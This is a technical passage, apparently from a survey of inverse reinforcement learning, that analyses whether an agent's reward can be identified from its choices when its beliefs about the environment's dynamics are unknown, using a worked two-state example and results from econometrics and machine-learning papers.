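Predictions can differ even more if rewards depend on the next state. An agent with reversed beliefs expects "stay" in A to lead to B, so its policy doesn't constrain the reward for choosing "stay" in A and remaining there. The same is true of the other three transitions it thinks impossible. After the correction, these four are the only transitions it expects. By the theorem, the observer can assign them rewards that make optimal any new policy that gives both actions a positive probability in each state. In the third row, for instance, the 0.78 for "stay" in A might be a reward for the action itself or for being taken to B. The first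 reading gives the 96% in the table, while the second is compatible with the previous subsection's reward that fits every belief, under which the agent continues at 80%.

Researchers often remove the freedom in v by convention. van der Laan, Kallus and Bibaut (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Using Just Classification and a Few Regressions*, describe two common ones: setting the reward of a reference action to zero in every state, or making the rewards in each state average to zero. They show that any convention of this type picks out exactly one reward for known dynamics, which an algorithm can find by estimating the policy and then solving a linear equation. If the observer knows that the agent's beliefs are reversed, the conventions give these predictions for what it will do once it learns the truth:

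| Convention | δ | "Stay" in A after correction |
|---|---|---|
| "Stay" has zero reward | −0.73 | 52% |
| "Go" has zero reward | 13.86 | almost 100% |
| The two rewards average to zero | 0 | 80% |

All three conventions fit the observed behaviour perfectly, which is why Rawat and Rust call the assumption of a known reference reward "far from innocuous". The assumption is reasonable if the reference action is something like leaving a shop without buying anything, but neither action in the example obviously has a reward of zero.

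### Which predictions can the observer still make?

Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021), in *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models*, give a general test for whether a prediction, such as the effect of a new tax or subsidy, depends on the unknown part of the reward. They write all the payoffs in terms of those of one reference action, which the data don't determine, and check whether the predicted behaviour changes as the reference payoffs change. They assume that the agent knows the transition probabilities, so the results carry over to an agent with false beliefs only if the observer knows those beliefs.

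One prediction that passes the test is the response to a payment fixed in advance. By the inversion formula, the agent's real reward differs from λ log π only by shaping under the agent's beliefs. Adding the same payment g(s,a) to both doesn't change that difference, so the two rewards still produce the same policy. The observer can therefore add g to λ log π and solve for the new behaviour without knowing the real reward. But the solution depends on the agent's beliefs. Suppose someone pays the agent 1 for every step it spends in A. If it knows what its actions do, it will choose "stay" in A 91% of the time instead of 80%. If it has them reversed, it will choose "stay" only 62% of the time, because it thinks "go" will keep it in A.

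Percentage changes usually fail the test, since a percentage of an unknown payoff is itself unknown. In fact, Kalouptsidi and colleagues prove that, among changes that are linear in the payoffs plus a fixed amount, only three kinds have predictable effects whatever the transition probabilities are:

- adding amounts fixed in advance, which may differ between states and actions
- multiplying every payoff by the same number
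- adding one common amount to every payoff

Other changes to the payoffs have predictable effects only for particular transition probabilities.

Kalouptsidi and colleagues illustrate this with a model of American farmland in which the owner of each field decides whether to plant crops. An earlier version assumed that some of the costs of switching between land uses were zero. Kalouptsidi and colleagues used resale prices to measure what the land was worth to its owners, which let them estimate those costs and reject the assumption that they were zero. The old and new models gave the same predictions for how land use would respond in the long run to a lasting change in the returns from crops. Their predictions differed for a higher cost of replanting, which stood in for a tax on fertilizer, and in some cases went in opposite directions.

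The observer can also predict what happens if an action becomes unavailable, provided the agent's beliefs about the remaining actions don't change. van der Laan and colleagues extend this to menus of actions that differ from state to state, again using log π in place of the unknown reward. Suppose "go" becomes unavailable in B, leaving only "stay", and the agent knows this. If it also knows how the actions work, it knows it can't leave B, and it will choose "go" in A only about once in a million times. If it mistakes each action for the other, it expects "stay" to take it from B back to A, so it will choose "go" in A 38% of the time and eventually get stuck in B.

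Correcting the agent's beliefs changes the transition probabilities it plans with, and this is the case in which the log π method breaks down. Kalouptsidi and colleagues show that the behaviour after such a change is predictable only if the matrix

(I − γFₐ)(I − γF_J)⁻¹

stays the same for every action a. Here Fₐ is the table of transition probabilities for action a, F_J is the table for the reference action, and I is the identity matrix. This is equivalent to requiring that the equation for shared rewards has a solution w for every possible v. Value-distinguishing beliefs are the opposite extreme, where only constant values work. If the agent was already right about at least one action in each state, the condition holds only when the old and new beliefs are identical. So correcting even one mistake about one action can have different effects on agents that have behaved identically until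 then.

Predicting behaviour is also not enough to tell whether a change makes the agent better off. Kalouptsidi and colleagues find that identifying the effect on welfare requires a further condition, which payments fixed in advance satisfy and percentage changes do not. Their model measures welfare as the value the agent expects, which is fair if the agent's beliefs are true. But an agent that believes its actions have each other's effects can expect to gain from a change that leaves it worse off.

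### Acting when many rewards fit

If the data don't settle a prediction, the observer can still report the range of possible answers. Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues derive the tightest bounds that the data and assumptions allow in *Partial Identification and Inference for Dynamic Models and Counterfactuals*, and show that when the outcome is a single number, its possible values form an interval. In the two-state example with beliefs known to be reversed, the interval for "stay" in A after the correction runs from 0% to 100%. If the observer assumes that no two of the four rewards differ by more than 2, then δ must lie between −1.78 and 0.32, and the interval shrinks to between 14% and 88%. That is still too wide to tell whether the agent will spend most of its time in A or in B.

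Someone who has to act on the agent's behalf must make a decision even when many rewards fit the data. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, criticize most existing methods for picking an arbitrary reward that fits and treating it as the true one. They propose choosing the option with the smallest worst-case loss across all the rewards that fit. The user can also use the size of that loss to judge whether the data are good enough for the intended purpose, such as planning in an environment with different dynamics.

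Suppose a helper controls the two-state system, knows what the actions do, and starts in A. It has narrowed the possibilities to the two original stories, so keeping the agent in the wrong state for good results in a loss of 13.86, as before. The helper minimizes its worst-case expected loss by tossing a fair coin to decide whether to stay in A or move to B for good, which makes the expected loss 6.93 under either story. Without the restriction to two stories, the possible loss would have no upper limit, because it grows with v, which can be arbitrarily large. Lazzati and Metelli avoid this by requiring every reward to lie between zero and one.

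To report a single reward, their approach selects the one that minimizes the greatest distance to any reward that fits the data. The selected reward need not fit the data itself. For the two stories it is the midpoint, 0.77 in both states, so an agent with that reward would choose "stay" and "go" equally often, whatever it believed about the two actions.

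## Does the result depend on the softmax rule?

The term λ log π(a|s) in the reward formula comes from the softmax rule, which real agents may not follow. Other models of choice replace this term, but the method of building the reward stays the same. The observer first finds values Q(s,a) that would make the agent choose as observed. From these, the observer works out M(s), the value that this kind of agent expects from state s. The reward is what remains of Q after subtracting the discounted value of the next state:

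r(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γ Σₛ′ P̂(s′|s,a) M(s′)

For the agent in the previous sections, M(s) was the soft value. The beliefs P̂ enter the reward only through the subtraction, which works for any probabilities. An agent with this reward arrives at the intended Q as long as its equation for Q has a single solution. The contraction argument guarantees a single solution whenever changing every Q by at most Δ changes M by at most Δ.

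The logarithm is convenient but not necessary, because the construction only needs a Q that produces the observed choices. If those choices also determine Q up to a constant in each state, the observer can still freely choose one number per state for each set of beliefs.

### Softmax over the ordinary Q

*Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) proposed starting with a prior probability distribution over rewards and updating it on an expert's actions. Ramachandran and Amir show why a distribution is needed with a four-state problem in which the same behaviour could be aimed at any of three states. The expert in their model applies softmax to the ordinary optimal Q, so it plans as if it will always take the best action from the next step on. Rawat and Rust point out that this treats the noise in the expert's actions as error.

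To rationalize a policy for this agent, set Q(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + c(s), where c(s) is any number for each state. The best action is the one the agent takes most often. If π*(s) is the probability of that action, then M(s) = c(s) + λ log π*(s), and the reward is

r(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + c(s) − γ Σₛ′ P̂(s′|s,a) [c(s′) + λ log π*(s′)].

Adding back the discounted maximum of Q at the next state recovers Q, so Q solves the agent's Bellman equation. The exponential of Q(s,a)/λ is π(a|s) times a factor that is the same for every action, so the agent chooses actions with the observed probabilities. Skalse and Abate use the same reasoning to show that this model can produce any policy that gives every action a positive probability. They also prove that, for known dynamics, it leaves exactly the same ambiguity about the reward as the model with an entropy bonus.

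For the same Q, the model without an entropy bonus assigns a higher reward than the model with one. The difference is γλ times the expected value of log(1/π*(s′)), which is at most γλ log k. An agent with an entropy bonus gets part of its future value from the bonus, and without it the reward has to supply that part. In the two-state example, the favoured action has a probability of 0.8 in both states, so all four rewards rise by 0.20 and nothing else changes. Both original explanations still hold, and both give the preferred state a reward of 1.54.

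The reward that fits every belief also changes, to λ log(π(a|s)/π*(s)). This is zero for the favoured action and negative for the others, so the agent again expects the same future value whichever state it reaches.

Ramachandran and Amir let the reward depend only on the state, partly to avoid overfitting, which excludes most of these rewards. If an observer allowed any reward and also put a prior on the agent's beliefs, every consistent pair of reward and beliefs would give the data the same likelihood. The relative odds of two such pairs would then stay at their prior values, however much behaviour the observer recorded.

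### An agent that makes no mistakes

If the agent has no noise, it always chooses "stay" in A and "go" in B. Suitable rewards are 1 for the observed action in each state and 0 for any other action. The agent can never get more than 1 per step, and the observed policy gets 1 at every step. Any other action loses 1 immediately, which the agent can't make up later. With γ = 0.9, the observed action is worth 10 and the alternative 9, wherever the agent thinks they lead. The same construction works for any deterministic policy under any dynamics, and makes that policy the only optimal one. A reward of zero everywhere would also make the policy optimal, but it would make every other policy optimal too.

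Under softmax, only λ log π and its shifts by a constant make the policy fit every belief. Here, a whole region of rewards does. Suppose each reward differs from the 1 or 0 above by at most d. The observed action is then worth at least (1 − d)/(1 − γ), and any other action is worth at most d + γ(1 + d)/(1 − γ). The first is larger whenever d is less than (1 − γ)/2. With γ = 0.9, an observer can therefore change each of the four rewards independently by less than 0.05, and the policy remains optimal whatever the agent believes.

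A noiseless policy gives less information about the reward because it shows which action is best but not by how much. Skalse and Abate describe all the rewards that fit when the dynamics are known. The observer can pick any v, and this sets the reward of the observed action to v(s) − γ Σₛ′ P̂(s′|s,a) v(s′). The reward of every other action can be any number below the same expression evaluated for that action, whereas under softmax the log odds determine how far below the reward must be. With 25 states and 4 actions, the set of rewards that fit given beliefs therefore has 100 dimensions instead of the 25 under softmax, although inequalities still limit it.

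The choice of rule affects what the observer can infer even if the agent's beliefs are true. Skalse and Abate show that a softmax policy reveals how the agent ranks all policies in its environment, because how often the agent takes a worse action shows how much worse it considers that action. The observer can't learn this from an agent that always acts optimally. Except in trivial cases, there are always rewards that share an optimal policy but rank the other policies differently.

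### Other kinds of taste shock

On the economists' reading of the noise, softmax comes from taste shocks ε(a) with a Gumbel distribution. With two actions, it is easy to replace this with another distribution. The agent chooses "stay" when ε(go) − ε(stay) is less than Q(stay) − Q(go). If F(x) is the probability that the difference between the shocks is below x, then

Q(stay) − Q(go) = F⁻¹(π(stay)).

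With Gumbel shocks, the gap in action values equals the log odds, which are 1.39 in the example. With independent normal shocks of the same variance, the gap is 1.53. In both cases, the policy determines the gap exactly.

With more actions there is usually no such simple formula. Hotz and Miller proved in 1993 that the choice probabilities still determine every difference in Q if the shocks have a known, continuous density that is positive everywhere. Their proof showed that different sets of differences give different probabilities, but not that every set of probabilities comes from some set of differences. Without the second fact, an observer who assumed normal shocks might see a policy that no Q could explain. Norets and Takahashi (2013) noticed this gap and closed it in *On the surjectivity of the mapping between utilities and choice probabilities*, which proves that if the shocks have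 a density, every set of positive probabilities comes from some Q.

The rest of the construction is unchanged. M(s) is now the expected value of the largest total, Q(s,a) + ε(a), and Q(s,a) − M(s) depends only on the choice probabilities and the distribution of the shocks. This difference takes the place of λ log π(a|s) in the reward formula. Setting M to zero in every state again gives a reward that fits every belief:

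| Agent in the two-state example | Reward for the 80% action | Reward for the 20% action |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax with entropy bonus, or Gumbel shocks | −0.22 | −1.61 |
| Softmax over the ordinary Q | 0 | −1.39 |
| Normal shocks with the same variance | −0.20 | −1.73 |

The observer can't use the policy to choose between these rows. Norets and Takahashi note that, without restrictions on the agent's utilities, the distribution of the shocks can't even be narrowed to a range of possibilities from choice probabilities. The earlier counts therefore understate the freedom of an observer who doesn't know the distribution.

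Choice probabilities can also determine value differences when the shocks aren't simply added to the payoffs, as long as every combination of payoffs is possible. *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021), a survey of models of competing firms, attributes this result to Kristensen, Nesheim and de Paula.

### Actions never taken and states never visited

Under softmax, an action that is never taken needs an infinite penalty. Norets and Takahashi show that this is because the shocks can be arbitrarily large. If the shocks are bounded, an action with a finite Q can have zero probability, because even the most favourable shock isn't enough to make it the best. The policy then gives only an upper limit on that action's Q, much as it does for a noiseless agent.

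In a finite record, the observer can't distinguish an impossible action from a rare one. Skalse and Abate expect sensible algorithms to treat a missing action as having a small positive probability. But each tenfold reduction in that probability lowers the inferred reward by 2.30λ, so probabilities of one in a thousand and one in a million give rewards that differ by 6.9λ. No observation supports one probability over the other until the agent takes the action.

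The reward is even less determined when there are states the agent never visits, because the observer doesn't know the policy there and can fill in any choice probabilities. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that, even for a known environment, the reward is determined only up to shaping and changes in places the optimal policy never reaches. Skalse and Abate remove unreachable states from their model. This is harmless if the agent knows it can't reach them, but an agent with false beliefs may be trying to reach them.

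For example, add a third state, C, that no action in A or B actually leads to. Suppose the agent believes that "stay" in A and "go" in B lead to C, while the other two actions lead to A. If its reward depends only on the state, and C is worth 1.54 more to it than A, its choices will exactly match the observed 80–20 splits.

### Unknown temperature and discount factor

If the temperature λ is unknown, only the scale of the reward is undetermined. Skalse and Abate prove that assuming the wrong temperature still gives the correct inferred ranking of policies, and that for both softmax models, no other kind of error about the agent always preserves that ranking.

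The result assumes that the temperature is the same in every state. If the temperature is twice as high in A as in B, the same 80–20 splits imply a gap in Q of 2.77 in A and 1.39 in B. The observer could then no longer compare the strength of the agent's preferences in the two states. Magnac and Thesmar note that the model becomes less identified if the distribution of the shocks varies with the state.

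An unknown discount factor is a more serious problem, because the rewards that fit at different values of γ are not just rescaled versions of each other. Even the simple explanation that the agent wants A and knows the true dynamics fits the policy at any positive γ, with a reward of log 4 divided by γ for being in A. An agent with γ = 0.5 and a reward of 2.77 therefore behaves just like a more patient one with γ = 0.9 and a reward of 1.54.

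Abbring and Daljord, in *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, trace the general result to Lemma 3.3 of Rust's 1994 work. They say that researchers usually respond by fixing γ at a plausible value such as 0.95. This is risky, because two rewards that fit equally well at one discount factor can have very different implications at another. Shaping with a function h preserves the policy at γ, but at γ′ it leaves behind an extra reward of

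(γ′ − γ) Σₛ′ P̂(s′|s,a) h(s′).

Since h can be as large as the observer likes, this can overwhelm the original reward even if γ′ is very close to γ. Skalse and Abate prove that whenever the agent's actions can affect the next state, the resulting error can be as large as their measure of distance between rewards allows.

Abbring and Daljord look for evidence about γ in circumstances that affect future payoffs but not current ones. For example, a household might respond today to a rule that will change its energy costs next year. Their method requires the observer to know that two particular rewards are equal, and to know the rewards of a reference action. This usually narrows γ to a finite set of values, though not necessarily to one. It can also show that the assumptions are wrong. In the two-state example with true beliefs, suppose that "go" has zero reward and "stay" has the same reward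 in both states. The formula then requires 2 log 4/(1 + γ) to be zero, which is impossible for any discount factor. But the calculation uses the transition probabilities the agent believes, so an observer who doesn't know them can't do it.

People may not discount by a constant factor. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) studies agents whose preferences can change as time passes, such as someone who buys a gym membership intending to exercise and then goes home instead. The construction can still handle such agents. If the agent expects its later choices to follow its current preferences, the reward λ log(π(a|s)/π*(s)) works for any discounting, because the highest future value the agent thinks it can achieve is always zero. If the agent correctly predicts its own future choices, the rewards in each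 state can be shifted so that their average under π is zero. The agent then expects zero reward at every later step, however it discounts and whatever dynamics it assumes. In the example, the shifted rewards are 0.28 for the common action and −1.11 for the rare one.

### Noise that depends on beliefs

All of these models let the observer change the agent's beliefs without changing how it turns Q into choices. Models of rational inattention don't always allow this. In them, an agent is unsure what its options are worth and gives up some utility to find out. *Identification of Rational Inattention-Additive Random Utility Models* (2026) describes the resulting choices as softmax with an extra weight on each action, where the weights come from the agent's optimisation. If the weights depend on what the agent expected before it gathered information, two agents with the same Q but different expectations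 can behave differently. The exchange formula then fails because it assumes that keeping Q fixed also keeps the policy fixed. Rawat and Rust add that the standard theory covers a single choice, and that extending it to repeated decisions would mean including the agent's changing beliefs in the state.

Even then, a different reward might make up for the change in beliefs. For example, if the temperature λ depends on P̂ but is always positive, the observer can calculate λ for each P̂ and use it in the original formula. Every P̂ still fits the observed policy, but the reward λ log π now depends on P̂.

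The construction fails only if some beliefs make the observed choices impossible for every reward. Suppose an agent chooses randomly only when it is unsure where its actions lead, and otherwise always takes the best one. Barring exact ties, the 80–20 splits would then rule out both original explanations, because in each of them the agent is certain what its actions do. The observer could then learn something about the agent's beliefs from its policy alone, but only by knowing in advance how those beliefs affect the randomness of its choices.

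## Which dynamics are ruled out if reward depends only on the state?

If the observer allows any reward, a softmax agent's policy is compatible with every belief about the dynamics. Most of the rewards needed for this depend on the action, like the one for the agent that enjoyed choosing "stay" for its own sake. Many researchers instead assume a state-only reward, r(s), which depends only on where the agent is. The agent then prefers one action to another only because of where it believes they lead, so its choices are evidence about those beliefs.

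### A test of beliefs

For given beliefs P̂, every reward that fits the policy has the form

r(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σₛ′ P̂(s′|s,a) v(s′)

for some v. A state-only reward therefore exists exactly when some v makes the right side the same for every action in a state. Setting the expressions for two actions a and b equal cancels v(s) and leaves

γ Σₛ′ [P̂(s′|s,a) − P̂(s′|s,b)] v(s′) = λ log(π(a|s)/π(b|s)).

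So a state-only reward fits if and only if a single v satisfies this equation for every state and every pair of actions. Cao and colleagues state this as Theorem 5 for the agent's actual environment. As with the reward formula, the proof works for any transition probabilities, so the theorem also applies to the ones the agent believes in. Beliefs that meet this condition are called surviving dynamics.

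Beliefs are easiest to rule out when they give two actions identical effects in some state. The left side is then zero, so the agent must choose the two actions equally often. The agent in the two-state example chooses one action four times as often as the other, so it can't believe that its actions do nothing or that every action leads to B.

To test other beliefs in the example, let d(A) be how much more likely the agent thinks it is to be in A next if it chooses "stay" in A instead of "go". Let d(B) be how much more likely it thinks this is if it chooses "go" in B instead of "stay". With δ = v(A) − v(B), λ = 1 and γ = 0.9, the test requires

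0.9 d(A) δ = log 4 and 0.9 d(B) δ = log 4.

So d(A) and d(B) must be equal and not zero. Both are 1 if the agent knows how the actions work and −1 if it thinks they are reversed, so neither belief is ruled out. If the agent is right about A but thinks "go" gets it out of B only half the time, then d(A) is 1 and d(B) is 0.5, so that belief is ruled out. If it thinks "go" works only half the time in both states, both numbers are 0.5 and the belief is not ruled out.

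Some beliefs survive whatever the policy is. Pick two states x and y, give x a value higher than y by D, and let π*(s) be the probability of the agent's favourite action in s. Suppose the agent thinks that action a leads to x with probability

1 − λ log(π*(s)/π(a|s))/(γD)

and otherwise to y. If D is large enough, these are all genuine probabilities, and the test equations hold. An observer who knows nothing about the agent's beliefs therefore can't use its policy to refute the assumption of a state-only reward. The policy can only refute combinations of that assumption with particular beliefs.

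### How many dimensions are lost?

The policy supplies n(k − 1) independent equations. There are n values in v, but adding a constant to all of them changes nothing, so only n − 1 can help to solve the equations. For typical dynamics, the remaining equations are restrictions on P̂, and their number is

n(k − 1) − (n − 1) = nk − 2n + 1.

This is always 1 with two actions, regardless of the number of states. With 25 states and 4 actions, it is 51 out of the 2,400 dimensions of possible beliefs.

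These restrictions can be written without v. Each state-action pair gets a positive or negative weight, chosen so that the weights in each state sum to zero and the weighted next-state probabilities sum to zero for every next state. If the dynamics aren't ruled out, the same weighted sum of log π(a|s) must also be zero. For the agent that thinks "go" works half the time in B only, suitable weights are 1 and −1 for "stay" and "go" in A, and 2 and −2 for "stay" and "go" in B. The weighted sum of log π is then log 4 − 2 log 4 = −log 4, so these dynamics are ruled out.

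Requiring the reward to depend only on the state narrows the reward proportionally more than it narrows the beliefs about the dynamics. For typical surviving dynamics, v and the reward are each fixed up to a constant. The set of consistent pairs shrinks from 6 dimensions to 4 in the two-state example, and from 2,425 to 2,350 in the larger one. Of the 75 dimensions lost in the larger example, 24 are nearly all of the freedom to reshape the reward with v. The other 51 come from the beliefs, which keep about 98% of their dimensions.

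That percentage can mislead, because an alternative to the true dynamics will usually be ruled out if it was not designed to satisfy any of the 51 conditions. It is more useful to know which mistaken beliefs about the dynamics are not ruled out.

### Mistakes that leave no trace

Suppose that dynamics P and a state-only reward r fit the policy, with soft value v. Write Pₐ for the table whose row s lists the next-state probabilities after action a in state s. Now multiply each table by the same matrix M:

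P̂ₐ = PₐM.

The matrix M must be invertible, its rows must sum to one, and no entry of any P̂ₐ may be negative. If M itself has no negative entries, it describes how the agent confuses destinations. When an action would really lead to state x, the agent expects to end up in s′ with probability M(x,s′).

These beliefs always survive. Let v̂ = M⁻¹v. Then

(P̂ₐ − P̂_b)v̂ = (Pₐ − P_b)MM⁻¹v = (Pₐ − P_b)v,

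so v̂ passes the test under the new beliefs because v passed it under the old ones. The expected next value of each action is also unchanged, since P̂ₐv̂ = Pₐv. In the reward formula, only the term v(s) is different, so the new reward is

r̂(s) = r(s) + v̂(s) − v(s).

This reward still depends only on the state. M has n(n − 1) free numbers, so for typical dynamics the family has 600 dimensions when there are 25 states. In the two-state example, the family covers 2 of the 3 dimensions of the set of dynamics that are not ruled out.

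If the actions are reversed, M swaps A and B. Their soft values swap, and so do their rewards, which gives the second of the two original stories. So assuming a state-only reward doesn't settle the question the example began with.

Nor is this a quirk of having only two states. With two actions a and b and any number of states, swapping their effects everywhere reverses the sign of every difference between them, so v̂ = −v passes the test. The reward that goes with the swapped beliefs is

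r̂(s) = −r(s) + λ log[π(a|s)π(b|s)].

In the example, the last term is the same in both states, so the agent's preference changes sign. With more than two actions, dynamics that mix up the action labels usually fail the test, because a sign change no longer solves all the equations.

M can also represent an agent that doubts its control. Suppose the agent thinks that its choice is ignored 20% of the time, and that a fair coin then determines the next state. M is then 0.8 times the identity matrix plus 0.2 times the matrix with 0.5 in every entry. The agent now believes that choosing "stay" instead of "go" in A raises its chance of being in A next by only 0.8, so the same 80–20 split implies a stronger preference for A. That preference rises from 1.54 to log 4/(0.9 × 0.8), or about 1.93.

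With n states and a probability ε that the choice is ignored, the new reward is

r̂(s) = r(s) + (ε/(1 − ε))(v(s) − v̄),

where v̄ is the average of v over the states. As ε approaches one, the inferred preferences grow without limit. The change can also be large when ε is small, because v can vary much more between states than r does. A state with a low reward but excellent prospects can then overtake a state with a higher reward, even though the agent's beliefs are only slightly wrong.

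An observer also can't detect from the policy a mistake that changes the transition probabilities of every action in a state equally. For example, an agent might believe that wind adds c(s′|s) to the probability of each next state s′, whatever it does in s. As long as the results are still probabilities, the differences between the actions' transition probabilities stay the same, and so does v. By the exchange formula, the reward falls by γ Σₛ′ c(s′|s)v(s′), which doesn't depend on the action. The belief that "go" works only half the time in both states combines this kind of mistake with reduced control.

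The table shows the preferences that go with some of the beliefs that are not ruled out, and what each agent would do if it learned the true dynamics and kept its reward.

| Belief | Reward in A minus reward in B | "Stay" in A after correction |
|---|---|---|
| True | 1.54 | 80% |
| "Go" works half the time | 1.69 | 82% |
| Choices ignored 20% of the time | 1.93 | 85% |
| Reversed | −1.54 | 20% |
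| Reversed, and ignored 20% of the time | −1.93 | 15% |

No surviving belief gives a preference weaker than 1.54 in either direction. To see why, let d be the common value of d(A) and d(B). Let x be the believed chance that "stay" in A leads to A, and y the believed chance that "go" in B does. The reward formula gives a preference of δ[1 − 0.9(x − y)]. Since all the beliefs are probabilities, x and y can differ by at most 1 − |d|, and the size of δ is log 4/(0.9|d|). The preference is therefore at least

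log 4 × [1 + 1/(9|d|)]

in size, which is smallest when |d| = 1, where it equals 1.54. Every stronger preference is possible, because the agent may believe it has very little control.

So the observer learns that the agent cares which state it is in, and the minimum strength of that preference, but not which state it prefers. Once the agent learns the true dynamics, it will choose "stay" in A either at least 80% of the time or at most 20%. When reward could depend on more than the state, any percentage strictly between 0 and 100 was possible.

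### Rewards for arriving and for moving

Some models reward the agent for the state it reaches instead of the one it is in. The same dynamics are ruled out in both cases, provided γ is above zero. An agent with a state-only reward receives r(s) for its current state whatever it does, and then r(s′) one step later, discounted to γr(s′). Giving it γr(s′) immediately on arrival therefore leads to the same choices. Every state-only reward has an equivalent reward for the state reached, and vice versa. In the example, a reward of 1.54 for being in A becomes 1.39 for arriving there.

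A reward R(s,s′) that depends on both the current and the next state leaves much more freedom. Pick any v. The reward must then satisfy

Σₛ′ P̂(s′|s,a)[R(s,s′) + γv(s′)] = λ log π(a|s) + v(s)

for every action. For each state, this gives k equations for the n rewards of the moves that start there, and no other state's equations involve those rewards. They can be solved for any policy if the next-state distributions of the k actions are affinely independent. This means that no distribution can be made by mixing the others with weights that sum to one, even if some weights are negative. With two actions, it only means that their effects differ.

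The agent that thinks "go" works half the time in B only is therefore possible again, because a larger reward for moving from B to A can make up for the lower chance of success. With v set to zero, that move is worth 2.77 more to the agent than remaining in B, while remaining in A is worth 1.39 more than moving to B.

| Reward can depend on | Restrictions on beliefs, two-state example | Restrictions, 25 states and 4 actions |
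|---|---|---|
| Current state | 1 | 51 |
| Next state | 1 | 51 |
| Current and next state | 0 | 0 |
| Current state and action | 0 | 0 |

The zeros in the third row hold for typical beliefs, but not for all. If the agent thinks two actions have identical effects in some state, a reward that depends only on the current and next states can't explain why it prefers one to the other.

### What the assumption achieves when beliefs are known

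State-only rewards are popular mainly because they can solve a different problem, in which the observer knows the agent's beliefs and wants to recover its reward. Suppose that v and v + w both pass the test for the same dynamics P. Subtracting the equations shows that w must satisfy

Σₛ′ [P(s′|s,a) − P(s′|s,b)] w(s′) = 0

for every state and every pair of actions. In words, no action can change the expected value of w at the next step. Corollary 3 of Cao and colleagues proves that the reward is identified, up to an added constant, exactly when only constant functions w have this property.

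If v is fixed up to a constant, then so is the reward. Conversely, suppose that some w isn't constant. Adding it to v changes the reward by w(s) minus γ times the expected next value of w. This change is at least (1 − γ) max w where w is largest, and at most (1 − γ) min w where w is smallest. The change therefore varies between states, and the observer can't tell the old reward from the new one. In the two-state example with true beliefs, w must be equal in A and B, so the reward is identified and the agent prefers A by 1.54.

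Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give examples in which identification fails. One is a grid coloured like a checkerboard, where every action moves the agent to an adjacent square, which is always the opposite colour. The agent can't control the colour of its next square, so its choices don't reveal whether it prefers white or black. Adding an action that leaves the agent where it is solves the problem.

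Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this idea into a widely used algorithm. It trains a classifier to distinguish an expert's moves from those of a second policy, while training that policy to fool the classifier. The classifier gives each move a score,

f(s,s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s),

and computes the probability that the move came from the expert as exp(f)/(exp(f) + π(a|s)), where π is the second policy. If training succeeds completely, the two sources become indistinguishable and this probability is one half everywhere. Then f equals log π(a|s), with π now the expert's policy. With λ = 1 and deterministic transitions, the reward formula says that log π(a|s) = r(s) + γv(s′) − v(s), which has the same form as f. The hope is that g has learned the reward and h the soft value.

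Splitting the score this way works only if the split is unique. If g could depend on the action, it could equal log π(a|s), with h equal to zero. Fu and colleagues therefore restrict g to the state and require the states to be linked. Two states are linked directly if the agent can reach either of them in one step from some third state, and indirectly through a chain of such links. g equals the true reward plus a constant if all states are linked, the transitions are deterministic, and the true reward depends only on the state. The checkerboard fails the linking requirement because each square is linked only to squares of its own color.

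In one experiment, researchers taught a simulated four-legged "ant" to run, then shrank and disabled two of its legs. An ant trained on the recovered state-only reward learned to turn around and crawl with its hind legs, scoring 130.3 on average, compared with 315.5 for an ant trained on the true reward. Copying the original policy directly scored −58.8, and the ant didn't move forward. In another experiment, the expert had to reach a goal in a maze, and the researchers then moved the wall. Only the algorithm with a state-only reward consistently found the new route. Versions whose reward could depend on the action learned to prefer the old route, which was now blocked.

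Fu and colleagues also state a version of their theorem for random transitions, but it needs more than linked states. Suppose there are three states, A, B and C, and two actions. From any state, the first action leads to A, B and C with probabilities 50%, 25% and 25%, and the second with probabilities 25%, 50% and 25%. All the states are linked, but the agent has the same chance of reaching C whichever action it takes, so its policy can't reveal the reward for being there. Cao and colleagues fix the result by requiring each state to have as many actions with linearly independent next-state distributions as it has possible next states. Kang adds that the algorithm has another problem with random transitions, because its score depends on which next state occurs, while log π(a|s) does not.

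Researchers disagree about how much this matters in practice. Gleave and Toyer couldn't determine whether standard test environments, such as Atari games, satisfy the linking condition. *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) replaces it with the condition that the matrix P − I has rank one less than the number of states, where P now gives the transition probabilities averaged over the agent's policy and I is the identity matrix. In *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024) argue that large random environments nearly always meet this condition, and they attribute poor results to unstable training instead.

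But the rank condition isn't sufficient. If there are two states and every action moves the agent to the other one, the matrix P − I has rank one, as required, but the agent's choices don't affect where it goes. It chooses its actions equally often under any state-only reward, so the observer can't learn which state it prefers. The rank condition misses this because P is averaged over the policy, which discards the differences between actions, the observer's only evidence.

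### Why the guarantee fails for unknown beliefs

Corollary 3 gives one reward for each set of surviving dynamics, so an observer who doesn't know what the agent believes has a candidate reward for each surviving belief, and these can conflict. The two-state example meets every condition in the known-dynamics results, including deterministic transitions and linked states. An observer who assumes the agent's beliefs are true will therefore conclude that it prefers A by 1.54, even if it prefers B and is mistaken about which action does what. The observer can't detect this mistake from the data. The experiments by Fu and colleagues didn't test this problem, because the experts were programs trained in the same environment where they gave their demonstrations.

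Reddy and colleagues found that a standard algorithm couldn't recover users' rewards from misguided demonstrations if it assumed that the users' beliefs were true. It succeeded when they gave it a separately learned model of those beliefs. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics* (2016) had already proposed inferring the agent's reward, its beliefs and the real dynamics together. That formulation lets the reward depend on the action, so without further assumptions any belief about the dynamics still fits the observed behavior.

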